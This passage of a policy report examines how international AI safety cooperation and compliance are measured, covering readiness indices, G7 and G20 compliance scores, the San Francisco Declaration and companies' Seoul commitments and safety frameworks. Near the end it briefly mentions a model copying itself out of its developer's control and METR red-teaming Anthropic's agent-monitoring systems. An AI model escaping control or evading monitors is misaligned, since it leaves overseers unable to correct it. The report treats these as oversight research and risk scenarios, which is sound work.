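The report's one average covers the four indicators on cooperation and capacity building together, where 41% of all tiers were S or A. This average gives a national AI literacy programme and public consultation, which belong to one of the four indicators, as much weight as cross-border warnings, so the separate figures of 14 and 7 are more useful.

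### What public sources leave out

In the World Internet Conference assessment, a "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They acknowledge that they may have missed existing arrangements. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a country that maintains its government website and publishes regularly will get more yeses than one that has the same arrangements but publishes less about them. The assessment finds richer countries better prepared, and part of that difference may come from better documentation.

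The most sensitive cooperation is also the least likely to leave a public record. The United States and China have so far communicated about serious AI incidents largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA (2026), and their planned emergency mechanism was not yet working in mid-November. A researcher who counted only signed documents would miss those conversations even if they were effective, but could count an information-sharing arrangement as soon as the two governments signed it, whether or not it worked.

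The two assessments also share people. Zeng Yi led the AGILE Index and co-leads the World Internet Conference programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Lu Enmeng worked on both. Two Beijing research centres produced the AGILE Index with money from a Chinese state science programme. The World Internet Conference is also based in Beijing. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from British, French and other foreign organisations, but none from the American companies that build frontier models.

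This doesn't mean that the results favour China. The AGILE Index put the United States first, and the size of China's AI industry can easily explain its second place. The choice of what to include matters more. Neither assessment examines whether a country's export controls make cooperation harder, for instance, and an American team might have given more space to independent courts or a free press. When the two assessments agree, neither is independent confirmation of the other.

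Governments can also change their behaviour to suit a published rule. Under 6.1, a country that already attends UN talks and sits on the ISO/IEC committee can move from B to A by hosting a conference, which is much easier than building a team able to test frontier models alongside foreign colleagues. Once a ministry's reputation depends on the tier, governments are likely to host more conferences. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but then nobody outside could have spotted the problem with Country Y. A better solution is to require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a published joint test that names the models and the institutes that took part. Separate work would still be needed to judge whether the tests are any good and whether governments keep their promises, which the G7 compliance scores are meant to measure.

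### Whose participation matters most

The counts so far treat countries alike, but whether that is sensible depends on the kind of risk. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by whose effort decides the result. For climate change, the total effort matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a large country's cuts can make up for a small country's inaction. Eradicating smallpox was what Barrett calls a weakest-link problem. The result depended on whichever country did least, because as long as the virus was still spreading in one place, it could return to all the others.

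AI risks fall into both groups. Ordinary fraud with AI tools is closer to a total-effort problem, since each country that cracks down on it reduces the number of victims. A freely downloadable model that can help a novice make a pathogen is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one developer can create the risk by publishing such a model, even if all the others are cautious.

The risk of accidents has features of both. Suppose that ten developers build frontier models. Nine of them each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the tenth, which is careless, has a 5% chance. If the accidents are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is

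1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.95 ≈ 13.2%

Now suppose that an international agreement can bring any developer that joins down to 0.1%. The result depends on who joins.

| Who joins | Share of developers | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 13.2% |
| The nine careful developers | 90% | 5.9% |
| Only the careless one | 10% | 8.7% |
| All ten | 100% | 1.0% |

With the nine inside, participation is 90%, but the risk has fallen by only 56%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the outsider, whose 5% chance of an accident has not changed. Even if the nine were perfectly safe, the combined risk would still be 5%. Bringing in the outsider as well would reduce the combined risk to 1%.

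At the start, the risks in this example add up almost as tonnes of carbon do. The nine matter, since together they remove more than seven percentage points of risk by joining, but that is about 0.8 points each, whereas the careless developer removes 4.5 by joining alone. As the members improve, the problem becomes more like eradicating smallpox, and a negotiator's time is better spent on the outsider than on a second round of promises from the members.

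The example leaves out some things that could change the answer. The outsider's models might be much weaker, so its accidents would do less damage. But the agreement might make the outsider more dangerous, if customers and engineers moved there to avoid the members' rules. The outsider's yearly risk would have to rise from 5% to about 12.4% to cancel the whole benefit of the agreement. A smaller rise is easier to imagine, and it would cancel part of the benefit while participation stayed at 90%.

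### Counting computing power instead of countries

One response is to weight each country by its role in frontier AI. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75% of computing power and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. These estimates are enough to put rough limits on how much computing power each text covers.

| Text | Signatories | Share of computing power |
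|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | 28 countries and the EU | At least 90% |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | 75–85% |
| Paris statement | About 60 | 15–25% |
| New Delhi declaration | About 90 | At least 90% |
| Council of Europe convention, signed | 21 | 75–85% |
| Council of Europe convention, ratified | 1 | At most 10% |

The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories held at most a quarter of the total computing power, however, because the United States did not sign. The convention's coverage depends even more on whether signatures or ratifications are counted. Its signatories account for at least three-quarters of the computing power, but the only party that has ratified it accounts for a tenth or less.

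Weighting countries by their share of computing power can also mislead, because a country's own companies may not control the computers there. An American developer, for example, can train a model in a data centre in the Gulf. Weighting by the number of frontier models would avoid this, but it would put nearly all the weight on two countries and give most of the others zero, even though they can still report incidents, regulate what companies sell to their citizens or refuse to host a data centre. Neither weighting measures how much countries have committed to do. The governments of countries with at least 90% of the computing power signed the Bletchley declaration, which required almost nothing of them.

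More seriously, weighting by size could hide the careless developer. If the outsider in the example had 2% of the computing power, a weighted measure would put participation at 98%, and an official reading it would think the problem was nearly solved. Weighting suits dangers that grow with total frontier development. For dangers that one developer can cause alone, a published list of the developers and countries outside the agreement, with whatever is known about their safety practices, would be more useful.

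### When the cooperation is against somebody

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories call the declaration a shared endeavour to protect the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that AI depends on. These include technologies whose theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage.

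The declaration does not name any hostile actor. When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the State Department said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA. But *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes it as an attempt to reduce dependence on China. The Chinese government seems to have read it similarly. Asked about the declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

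This is cooperation by Keohane's definition if the ten governments adjust their policies to suit each other. He does not require outsiders to benefit, so oil exporters who agree to restrict production are cooperating even if drivers pay more for fuel as a result.

The declaration is less clearly cooperation on AI *safety*, though part of it might count. Making a model's weights harder to steal protects them from criminals as well as from rival governments, and a power grid that can withstand a state's hackers will also better withstand an AI agent that has escaped control. But the signatories also aim for economic growth and leadership in technology. Of the five working groups they proposed, one is on security and resilience. The others cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, and "safe harbors" and security hubs for those supply chains. Delegates discussed what the groups might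 deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so for now there is only an output to count.

Some of this work could make the world less safe. A Chinese developer that can't buy the chips it wants may have less reason to share test results with American institutes and more reason to hurry. An American official could reply that restricting chip sales keeps dangerous capabilities away from a government that might misuse them. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

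A simpler test is to ask whether a country outside the bloc would want a project to succeed. China, for example, gains if criminals find it harder to steal American models, but loses if the signatories agree to stop selling it chips. An evaluator could count the projects an outside country would want as safety cooperation and list the rest separately. Many projects will probably both help and hurt outside countries, which would make them hard to classify. For example, the same security measures may protect a chip factory from sabotage and keep its technology from China.

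Existing counts make no such distinction. If the World Internet Conference repeated its assessment, a signature in San Francisco would probably meet its condition of having signed a joint international statement on AI, just as one at Bletchley would. The number of participants is also unusually open to interpretation, and the size of the coalition could truthfully be given as 10, 26 or 35. Ten signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 26 participants (24 countries, the EU and Taiwan) and notes that 35 economies signed a related statement in June. Bean defends the initiative but acknowledges that critics find its membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and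 Mexico.

Adding up the members of rival blocs would be a worse measure. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, had grown from 29 members to 37 by late November, according to The Standard. Adding the 26 members of Pax Silica gives 63 memberships, but this total could keep rising while the two blocs dealt with each other less and less. The total also counts Kazakhstan twice, because Kazakhstan belongs to both.

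Counting links between countries would show the division better. The ten signatories in San Francisco form 45 pairs, all inside the bloc. Days after signing, Australia agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI safety and governance. That adds only one pair, but it connects a member of the bloc to the country with the second-largest share of computing power. Singapore also talked to China, but about using AI in healthcare and manufacturing, which would count as cooperation on AI but not on safety. An evaluator who reported links within blocs separately from links between them would at least notice if only the first kind were growing.

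## Do governments do what they promised each other?

Checking whether governments kept their promises requires comparing each promise with each government's later actions, not just counting signatures. Volunteers from the G7 Research Group have done this for the G7 every year since 1996. The group is a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto.

### How the scoring works

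The group picks about 20 of the promises made at a summit. For each promise it writes a rule setting out what counts as keeping it. Its analysts then search official documents and news reports for relevant actions by the seven countries and the EU, starting on the day after the summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or for acting against the promise. The average of the eight scores is the score for the promise, and the average over all the promises is the score for the summit. The group also converts each score to a percentage:

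percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, for example, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including help with access to computing power. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave +1 to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU, and 0 to Japan and the United States. The average across the eight members was +0.75, or 88%.

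The percentages overstate how often members fully kept their promises, because partial compliance counts as 50%. Only six of the eight members, or 75%, fully kept the promise on small firms. The summit as a whole scored +0.61, which converts to 80%, but only 106 of the 160 individual scores, or 66%, were +1 (full compliance). Politicians quote these percentages. *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) reproduces a 2015 remark in which Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, cited the Toronto group's compliance rate of about 80%. Her listeners could easily have taken this to mean that governments kept four out of five promises.

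### What the scores cover

The table combines the Kananaskis results with results for earlier summits from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), and Byrd.

| Summit | Promises made | Promises scored | Average | Scored promises about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biarritz, 2019 | 71 | 21 | +0.59 (79%) | Sharing AI research and best practice: +1.00 |
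| Hiroshima, 2023 | 653 | 20 | +0.91 (96%) | None |
| Apulia, 2024 | 469 | 20 | +0.83 (92%) | Inclusive AI at work: +0.88 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 20 | +0.61 (80%) | AI for small firms: +0.75; AI in energy systems: +0.75 |

None of the four AI promises is about safety. The closest in the 2023 selection was a promise to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem", which scored +0.88. The selections for 2018, 2021 and 2022 contained nothing on AI, judging by the lists in *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019), *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022) and *2022 G7 Elmau Summit Final Compliance Report* (Sharma and Moharir, 2023).

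Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 23 AI promises in 2018, the first year in which any appeared. Its figures for AI's share of all technology promises imply about 29 AI promises in 2024 and about 47 in 2025. The Toronto group scored compliance with only one of the 2024 promises and two of the 2025 promises.

Some of the promises it left out were more closely related to safety. In 2023, G7 leaders said they would set up a working group on generative AI (RTÉ, *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*). A year later, they promised closer coordination between their AI institutes (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence, science, technology*) and a framework for monitoring whether AI developers follow the G7's code of conduct (MLex, *G7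 to launch AI action plan for the workspace*, 2024).

G7 France: The Évian Summit, a publication for the leaders' 2026 meeting, explains that for 2025 the group selected promises to reflect the spread of subjects and the host's priorities, and favoured the subjects with the most promises. This is a sensible way to describe a summit, but because the selection isn't random, a score of +0.75 for AI in small firms doesn't show how governments treated a promise about testing.

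The average fell from +0.91 to +0.61, but the 20 promises were different each year, so it is hard to tell whether governments became less reliable or the later promises were harder to keep. Small differences mean nothing, since even the score for the 2022 summit varies from +0.83 in Sharma and Moharir to +0.81 in the later reports.

Scott also calculates an average score for the 22 promises on digital technology and AI that the group has scored since 2000. It is 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects. But the individual members' averages on these promises, which range from 51% for Italy to 90% for Britain, have a mean of about 77%, so the gap may not be real. Some of the 22 promises are about the "digital divide" and date from the time of dial-up internet.

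### What earned full marks

In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", in order to understand and share research and best practice and to bring international AI initiatives together. The analysts divided this promise into four parts: understanding AI better, sharing results, sharing best practices, and helping to develop international best practices. A government scored +1 if it acted on three or more parts, 0 if it acted on two, and −1 if it acted on one or none. All eight members scored +1.

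The evidence for Canada keeping its promise began with the Global Partnership on AI, which it founded with France and others to bring officials and experts together. Soon afterwards, the Canadian government promised CAD 10 million over five years for a research centre in Montreal linked to the partnership. The partnership and the funding were real actions. But by Byrd's account, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron established the partnership on 26 August 2019, the last day of the summit, so it falls a day outside the period the analysts were supposed to assess. The same chapter cites a May 2019 Canadian announcement about working with France on the responsible use of AI, so the summit promise can hardly have caused a project that was already under way three months earlier.

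The Toronto group's sister project on the G20, a larger forum that includes China, India and Russia, did score a promise that mentions risk. At New Delhi in 2023, the leaders said they would promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI. Their aims were to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and "mitigate risks". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members +1 on this promise.

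Raina and Batra define mitigating risks as reducing the severity or probability of potential losses, but their scoring rule doesn't require any such reduction. It requires a member only to promote cooperation, which could include a verbal affirmation or support for existing work, and to advance discussions on governance. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution that passed by consensus, so any government that didn't object could claim the same credit for the resolution. Argentina was also credited with taking part in adopting the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2024, though it is not among the 21 signatories.

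The analysts are only partly to blame for this, since they have to score promises as leaders worded them. When leaders promise to discuss something, a government complies by discussing it.

Governments can comply with a promise without making progress toward its goal. For example, at Apulia in 2024 the G7 leaders reiterated their "unwavering commitment to the vision of the two-state solution" for Israel and Palestine. Rudolph and MacKellar gave all eight members +1 for the period up to 15 May 2025, a score of 100%. On that date Israel was still at war in Gaza and no talks on creating two states were under way. The score can still be right, because governments that kept supporting the vision in speeches and votes did what they had promised.

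### Depth, or how much a promise asks for

High compliance may also mean that governments mostly sign agreements that are easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), which has shaped the debate among political scientists ever since. They agreed with earlier scholars that governments mostly keep their international agreements without any threat of punishment, but rejected those scholars' conclusion that punishment matters little.

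An agreement's *depth* is how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans what nobody planned to do has no depth, and its members will comply perfectly. As an agreement gets deeper, each party gains more by cheating, so it takes a stronger threat of punishment to make them all comply.

An invented example shows how fast the temptation can grow. Two countries build frontier AI, and each decides how many weeks of safety testing its developers must do before a release. Every week of testing in either country gains each government 4 points a year, because an accident would harm both. A country that tests for *w* weeks loses *w*<sup>2</sup> points a year to delay. A government acting alone would choose two weeks, because a third week would lose it 5 points and gain it only 4. An agreement can require the same two weeks, or more.

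| Testing required by the agreement | Depth | Yearly gain to each country if both comply | Yearly gain from secretly going back to two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 1 week | 3 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 | 4 |

With the two-week agreement, compliance would be 100% but there would be no benefit. The four-week agreement is the best the two countries can do together. Moving from the three-week agreement to the four-week one raises the benefit by a third but quadruples the gain from cheating.

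Suppose each country threatens to go back to two weeks for a year after any year in which another country cheats. Under the three-week agreement, a country that cheated would gain 1 point and then lose 3, so the threat should work. Under the four-week agreement, it would gain 4 and then lose 4, so the countries would need a harsher threat. This assumes that somebody notices the cheating within a year.

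G7 members face only some embarrassment for breaking a promise, so on this argument the promises they reliably keep are probably shallow. The AI promises fit this pattern. The one on small firms uses the word "sustain", so a government can keep it by continuing a programme it already has. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a Canadian ministry's account of what members have done, lists Japan's AI law among the steps taken, but the Japanese parliament passed that law in May 2025, a month before the leaders met in Kananaskis.

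The link between vague promises and high scores is less consistent on the other subjects. In 2025 the members got +1.00 for "taking actions that support biological diversity" and for continuing to work with developing countries on infrastructure, both of which are hard to fail. The lowest score, −0.38, went to a much more specific promise to draw up a roadmap for the critical minerals market with a minimum set of criteria. But a vague promise to foster a "common understanding" of how governments persecute their critics abroad scored only +0.13, and in 2024 all eight members got +1 for a very specific promise to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year.

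The loans may be a counterexample to the argument by Downs and his co-authors, since $50 billion is a lot to deliver when there is no penalty for failing. However, the cost to G7 taxpayers was less than $50 billion, because the plan was to repay the loans with proceeds from frozen Russian assets. The depth of the promise depends on how much the members would have lent without it, which the compliance score doesn't measure.

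### Why governments break promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, were the main targets of this criticism. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, because they have usually helped write the treaty and made sure they can accept its terms. Officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine, since reconsidering every obligation each time it comes up would take too much effort.

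In this account, governments usually fail to keep their promises because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the staff, money or control over their own companies, or because the change takes time. The remedies are therefore clearer rules, open reporting, help in settling disputes, and technical assistance. Punishing a government that can't comply would do little, and other governments rarely want to take on the burden of imposing the punishment.

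The Chayeses also answered the charge of shallowness. They held that governments work out their interests while they negotiate, so a promise that requires nothing new when it is signed may record a change that the negotiations had already caused. The AI partnership between Canada and France may be an example. G7 leaders had agreed on a "common vision" for AI in 2018, and those talks may have led to the cooperation that the 2019 promise merely described. If so, scoring only the 2019 promise would miss the effect of earlier summits.

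The best evidence from the G7 on why promises fail goes against the Chayeses. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the American score for the 2024 promises fell from +0.90 to +0.50. The other seven members' scores rose or stayed the same, and the 20 promises were the same both times, so neither harder promises nor vaguer wording can explain the drop. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January. By May the United States had only partial scores on clean energy in developing countries, decarbonising its power sector and health services for women, and −1 on finance for climate adaptation. The American government's policies had changed despite its summit promises, but it had not become less capable in five months.

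Lack of capacity is a more convincing explanation outside the G7. If an AI safety institute with a handful of staff failed to take part in a joint test, lending it engineers would be more useful than accusing its government of bad faith. In a table of scores, a government that tried and couldn't do what it promised might get the same 0 as one that never tried.

The Chayeses wrote mainly about treaties, where ambiguous wording leads to disputes over whether a government has complied. In the G7 and G20 scores, it more often leads to a +1, because almost any activity fits the words.

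### Which AI promises anyone could check

One way to sort AI promises is by what a government would have to do, or fail to do, to break them. Most of the promises in the table come from the G7. The Seoul promise comes from a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, separate from the leaders' declaration. The ministers said they would identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

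| Promise | What would break it | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a common blueprint for AI in small firms (G7, 2025) | No blueprint | Yes. It appeared in December 2025 |
| Set up a reporting framework for AI developers (G7, 2024) | No framework | Yes. It exists |
| Prepare proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks (Seoul ministers, 2024) | No proposals by February 2025 | Mostly. The Paris statement set no thresholds |
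| Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms (G7, 2025) | Lower investment | Only with figures for earlier years |
| Deepen coordination between AI institutes (G7, 2024) | No more coordination than before | Only with an agreed way to measure it |
| Ask ministers to explore investments in AI for public services (G7, 2025) | Ministers never discuss it | Hardly |
| Continue to explore ways to share AI research (G7, 2019) | Nobody explores anything | Hardly |
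| Promote cooperation and discussion on AI governance (G20, 2023) | Near silence | Hardly |

How easily a commitment can be checked depends mostly on its verb. The G7 leaders' statement from Kananaskis includes commitments to "publish a common blueprint" and "explore strategic investments". Anyone can check whether the blueprint exists, but a single meeting might count as exploring.

A promise can be easy to check and still shallow. The G7 published *The SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) within six months, as promised, but publishing a document is only an output. The reporting framework goes further, since companies are asked to do something, though whether they keep to their code is a separate matter. The Seoul thresholds could have been the deepest of the eight promises, because if governments agree on a level of risk that no model may exceed, a developer may one day have to stop. Governments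 also had the least to show for this promise by their own deadline, as Downs et al. would have predicted, although one case proves little. The promise has no −1 because the Toronto group scores G7 and G20 summits, not the AI summits.

Negotiators sometimes have good reasons for vague wording. Nobody could have written a precise definition of "frontier AI" in 2023 that would still fit in 2026, and requiring a fixed number of tests might push institutes to run quick ones. Vague wording also lets governments that disagree sign the same text, as the Chayeses noted about treaties. But it also means no one can later tell whether those governments did what they promised.

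Instead of promising to deepen coordination, the G7 members could have promised that each institute would take part in two joint tests of frontier models a year and publish the results. Outsiders could check that in an hour. To judge how much the promise would change what the institutes do, they would also need to know how many joint tests each institute was already running when the leaders made it.

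The Toronto group could collect that kind of information itself. It already assesses actions from the day after each summit, and it could add a short note on what every member was doing the day before the summit, such as how much Japan was spending on AI for small firms or which partnerships Canada had already announced. Readers could then tell whether a +1 was for a new policy or for continuing an existing one. The note wouldn't settle what caused a new policy, and it would miss changes governments made during the negotiations. But it would have shown that the Canadian and French work on AI began before the promise it helped to fulfil.

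## Do AI companies keep the commitments they made to governments?

Most promises governments make to each other about AI safety reduce risk only if companies act on them. Companies train the frontier models, decide when to release them and know the most about what goes wrong. This is why company conduct is one of the main outcomes to measure, and why governments have asked companies to sign commitments of their own.

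The early evidence was discouraging. At Bletchley in 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. This is only a rough measure of compliance, since a developer with no new model to release had nothing to hand over. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, the ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

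### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other companies had joined by 7 February 2025.

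The commitments are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a safety framework describing how it handles severe risks. The table summarises the eight numbered clauses of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), using the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Clause | What the company promises | What an outsider can check |
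|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Published assessments |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come | Whether the thresholds exist and are specific |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The explanation, but rarely the safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | The written process |
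| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Hardly anything |
| VI | Keep to clauses I–V, and assign roles and resources | Roles on paper |
| VII | Be open about how it carries out the clauses, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets | What it publishes, but not what it withholds |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks and its adherence | Whether an explanation exists |

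How hard the commitments are to keep depends largely on clause II, under which each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to seek "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody can veto the thresholds they choose. A company that sets its thresholds very high will find clause IV easy to keep. Clause VIII is even easier, since a company can satisfy it by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

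The evidence is strongest on whether a company published a framework, weaker on whether the framework contains what the company agreed to in Seoul, and weakest on whether the company follows it.

### Who published a framework

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including the four that joined later, so 60% had published a framework.

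A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. Counting those two would raise the share of signatories with a framework to 70%. Not counting xAI, whose framework was still a draft in March 2025, would instead lower the share to 55%.

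Of the 20 signatories, twelve had a framework for severe risks in March, and eight had none in December. It seems that none of the companies without one in March had adopted one by December, though some may have done so since.

The 60% share also doesn't show which companies are missing. The six include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu), and DeepSeek never signed. The share doesn't measure what the Seoul summit achieved either, because Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and the later policies may not have resulted from it.

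### What the frameworks contain

METR describes the frameworks as protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and reducing those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. This description roughly matches clauses I, III and VI. But METR warns that its index of the documents is not an endorsement of their substance.

Others were less impressed. MLex reported from the Paris summit that companies' responses to earlier international commitments were "patchy". Lisa Soder, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told the summit that the documents were not proving particularly useful. This is consistent with METR's count, because a company can produce a document that gives regulators very little information.

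The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares companies in its AI Safety Index. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) covers what companies tell governments when something goes wrong. The institute found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. It did find a sentence in the company's published framework about models that reach a critical capability level, the company's term for a danger threshold. If such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities".

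Google itself judges whether the model has reached the level, whether the risk is material and whether its safeguards have dealt with it. Even then, it only aims to share information with governments. Google could therefore learn something alarming about a model, tell no government and still be within its policy. It passes METR's test because it has published a framework, but this part of the framework is weak. "No information found" may mean that the company has a procedure it hasn't published.

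*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a larger omission. It mainly discusses the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits them with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But it argues that the policies deal almost entirely with prevention and include little on what a company would do together with others if prevention failed.

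One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody would be sure how serious this was, and the policies set no explicit trigger or response for it. Another is a cyberattack that disables the safety controls of a biological laboratory. The policies deal with each type of hazard separately, so they don't cover a chain of events that begins as one type and ends as another. In a real emergency, the developer, its cloud provider and the government might be discussing their plans for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others would decide.

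Mengesha thinks companies have good commercial reasons to leave this gap. Like countries, they face a collective action problem, because whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Vagueness also helps them in negotiations with regulators and competitors, and a written trigger limits managers' freedom. He cites experiments in which people had to pool contributions to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. Companies that each set their own thresholds under clause II are in a similar position.

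His remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", in which a public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard format, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for plans that conflict or leave gaps. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own threshold was met.

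Such a registry would make adherence much easier to judge, because "if X happens, we will do Y within a day" is more specific than a promise to manage risks responsibly. But it is only a proposal, and companies could file triggers so extreme that they would never have to act. Mengesha suggests an independent panel and rewards for better plans. It is hard to say whether a panel could tell a cautious trigger from a useless one before an emergency tests it.

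### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Some of the best public evidence on adherence is about Anthropic, because it has let outsiders examine its reports and systems. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and the section on automated research in its February risk report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

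Reading Anthropic's policy would not have revealed those gaps, because a company can keep a promise to monitor its agents and still miss things. If an index only deducted marks for known flaws, it would reward companies that let nobody look for flaws. The exercise should therefore count in Anthropic's favour under clause VIII, while the gaps count against its safeguards under clause III.

The reviewers see only what the company agrees to show them. METR has rules for protecting confidential information, so it may know things that it can't publish. A good review of one company is also not evidence about the others.

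Elsewhere the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. At the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI published an account of how it was meeting the Seoul commitments. The company cited the detailed reports it issues with new models and said it was updating its framework, including the risk thresholds. Outsiders can read the reports, but they can't tell from them whether OpenAI ever held a model back because of a threshold, or what it chose to leave out.

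Under the Seoul text, companies promise to assess risks and keep them within their thresholds, not to prevent every accident. So even a serious accident like the Hugging Face breach doesn't by itself show whether a company broke its commitments. To find a violation, an investigator would need OpenAI's risk assessment from before the test, the threshold that applied and a record of who approved the safeguards. If OpenAI skipped a step in its framework, the remedy is enforcement, but if the breach happened even though it followed every step, the framework was inadequate.

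### How to score a promise that a company rewrites

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold, can't find adequate safeguards, and carries on with a rival close behind. Whether it has kept its commitments depends on which text an evaluator uses.

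| Text | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Broken |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Kept |
| Clause IV of the Seoul commitments | Broken on a plain reading, but open to argument |

Clause IV makes no exception for competitors. However, the introduction to the Seoul text allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain the changes publicly. Anthropic could argue that this covers clause IV too. If that is right, a company would break its commitments only by changing its approach without explaining why.

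A serious argument supports Anthropic's condition. In the earlier example of ten developers, nine of them careful, the chance of an accident in a year was 13.2%. If one careful developer stopped work altogether, that chance would fall only to 12.3%, and the developer's customers might move to the careless one.

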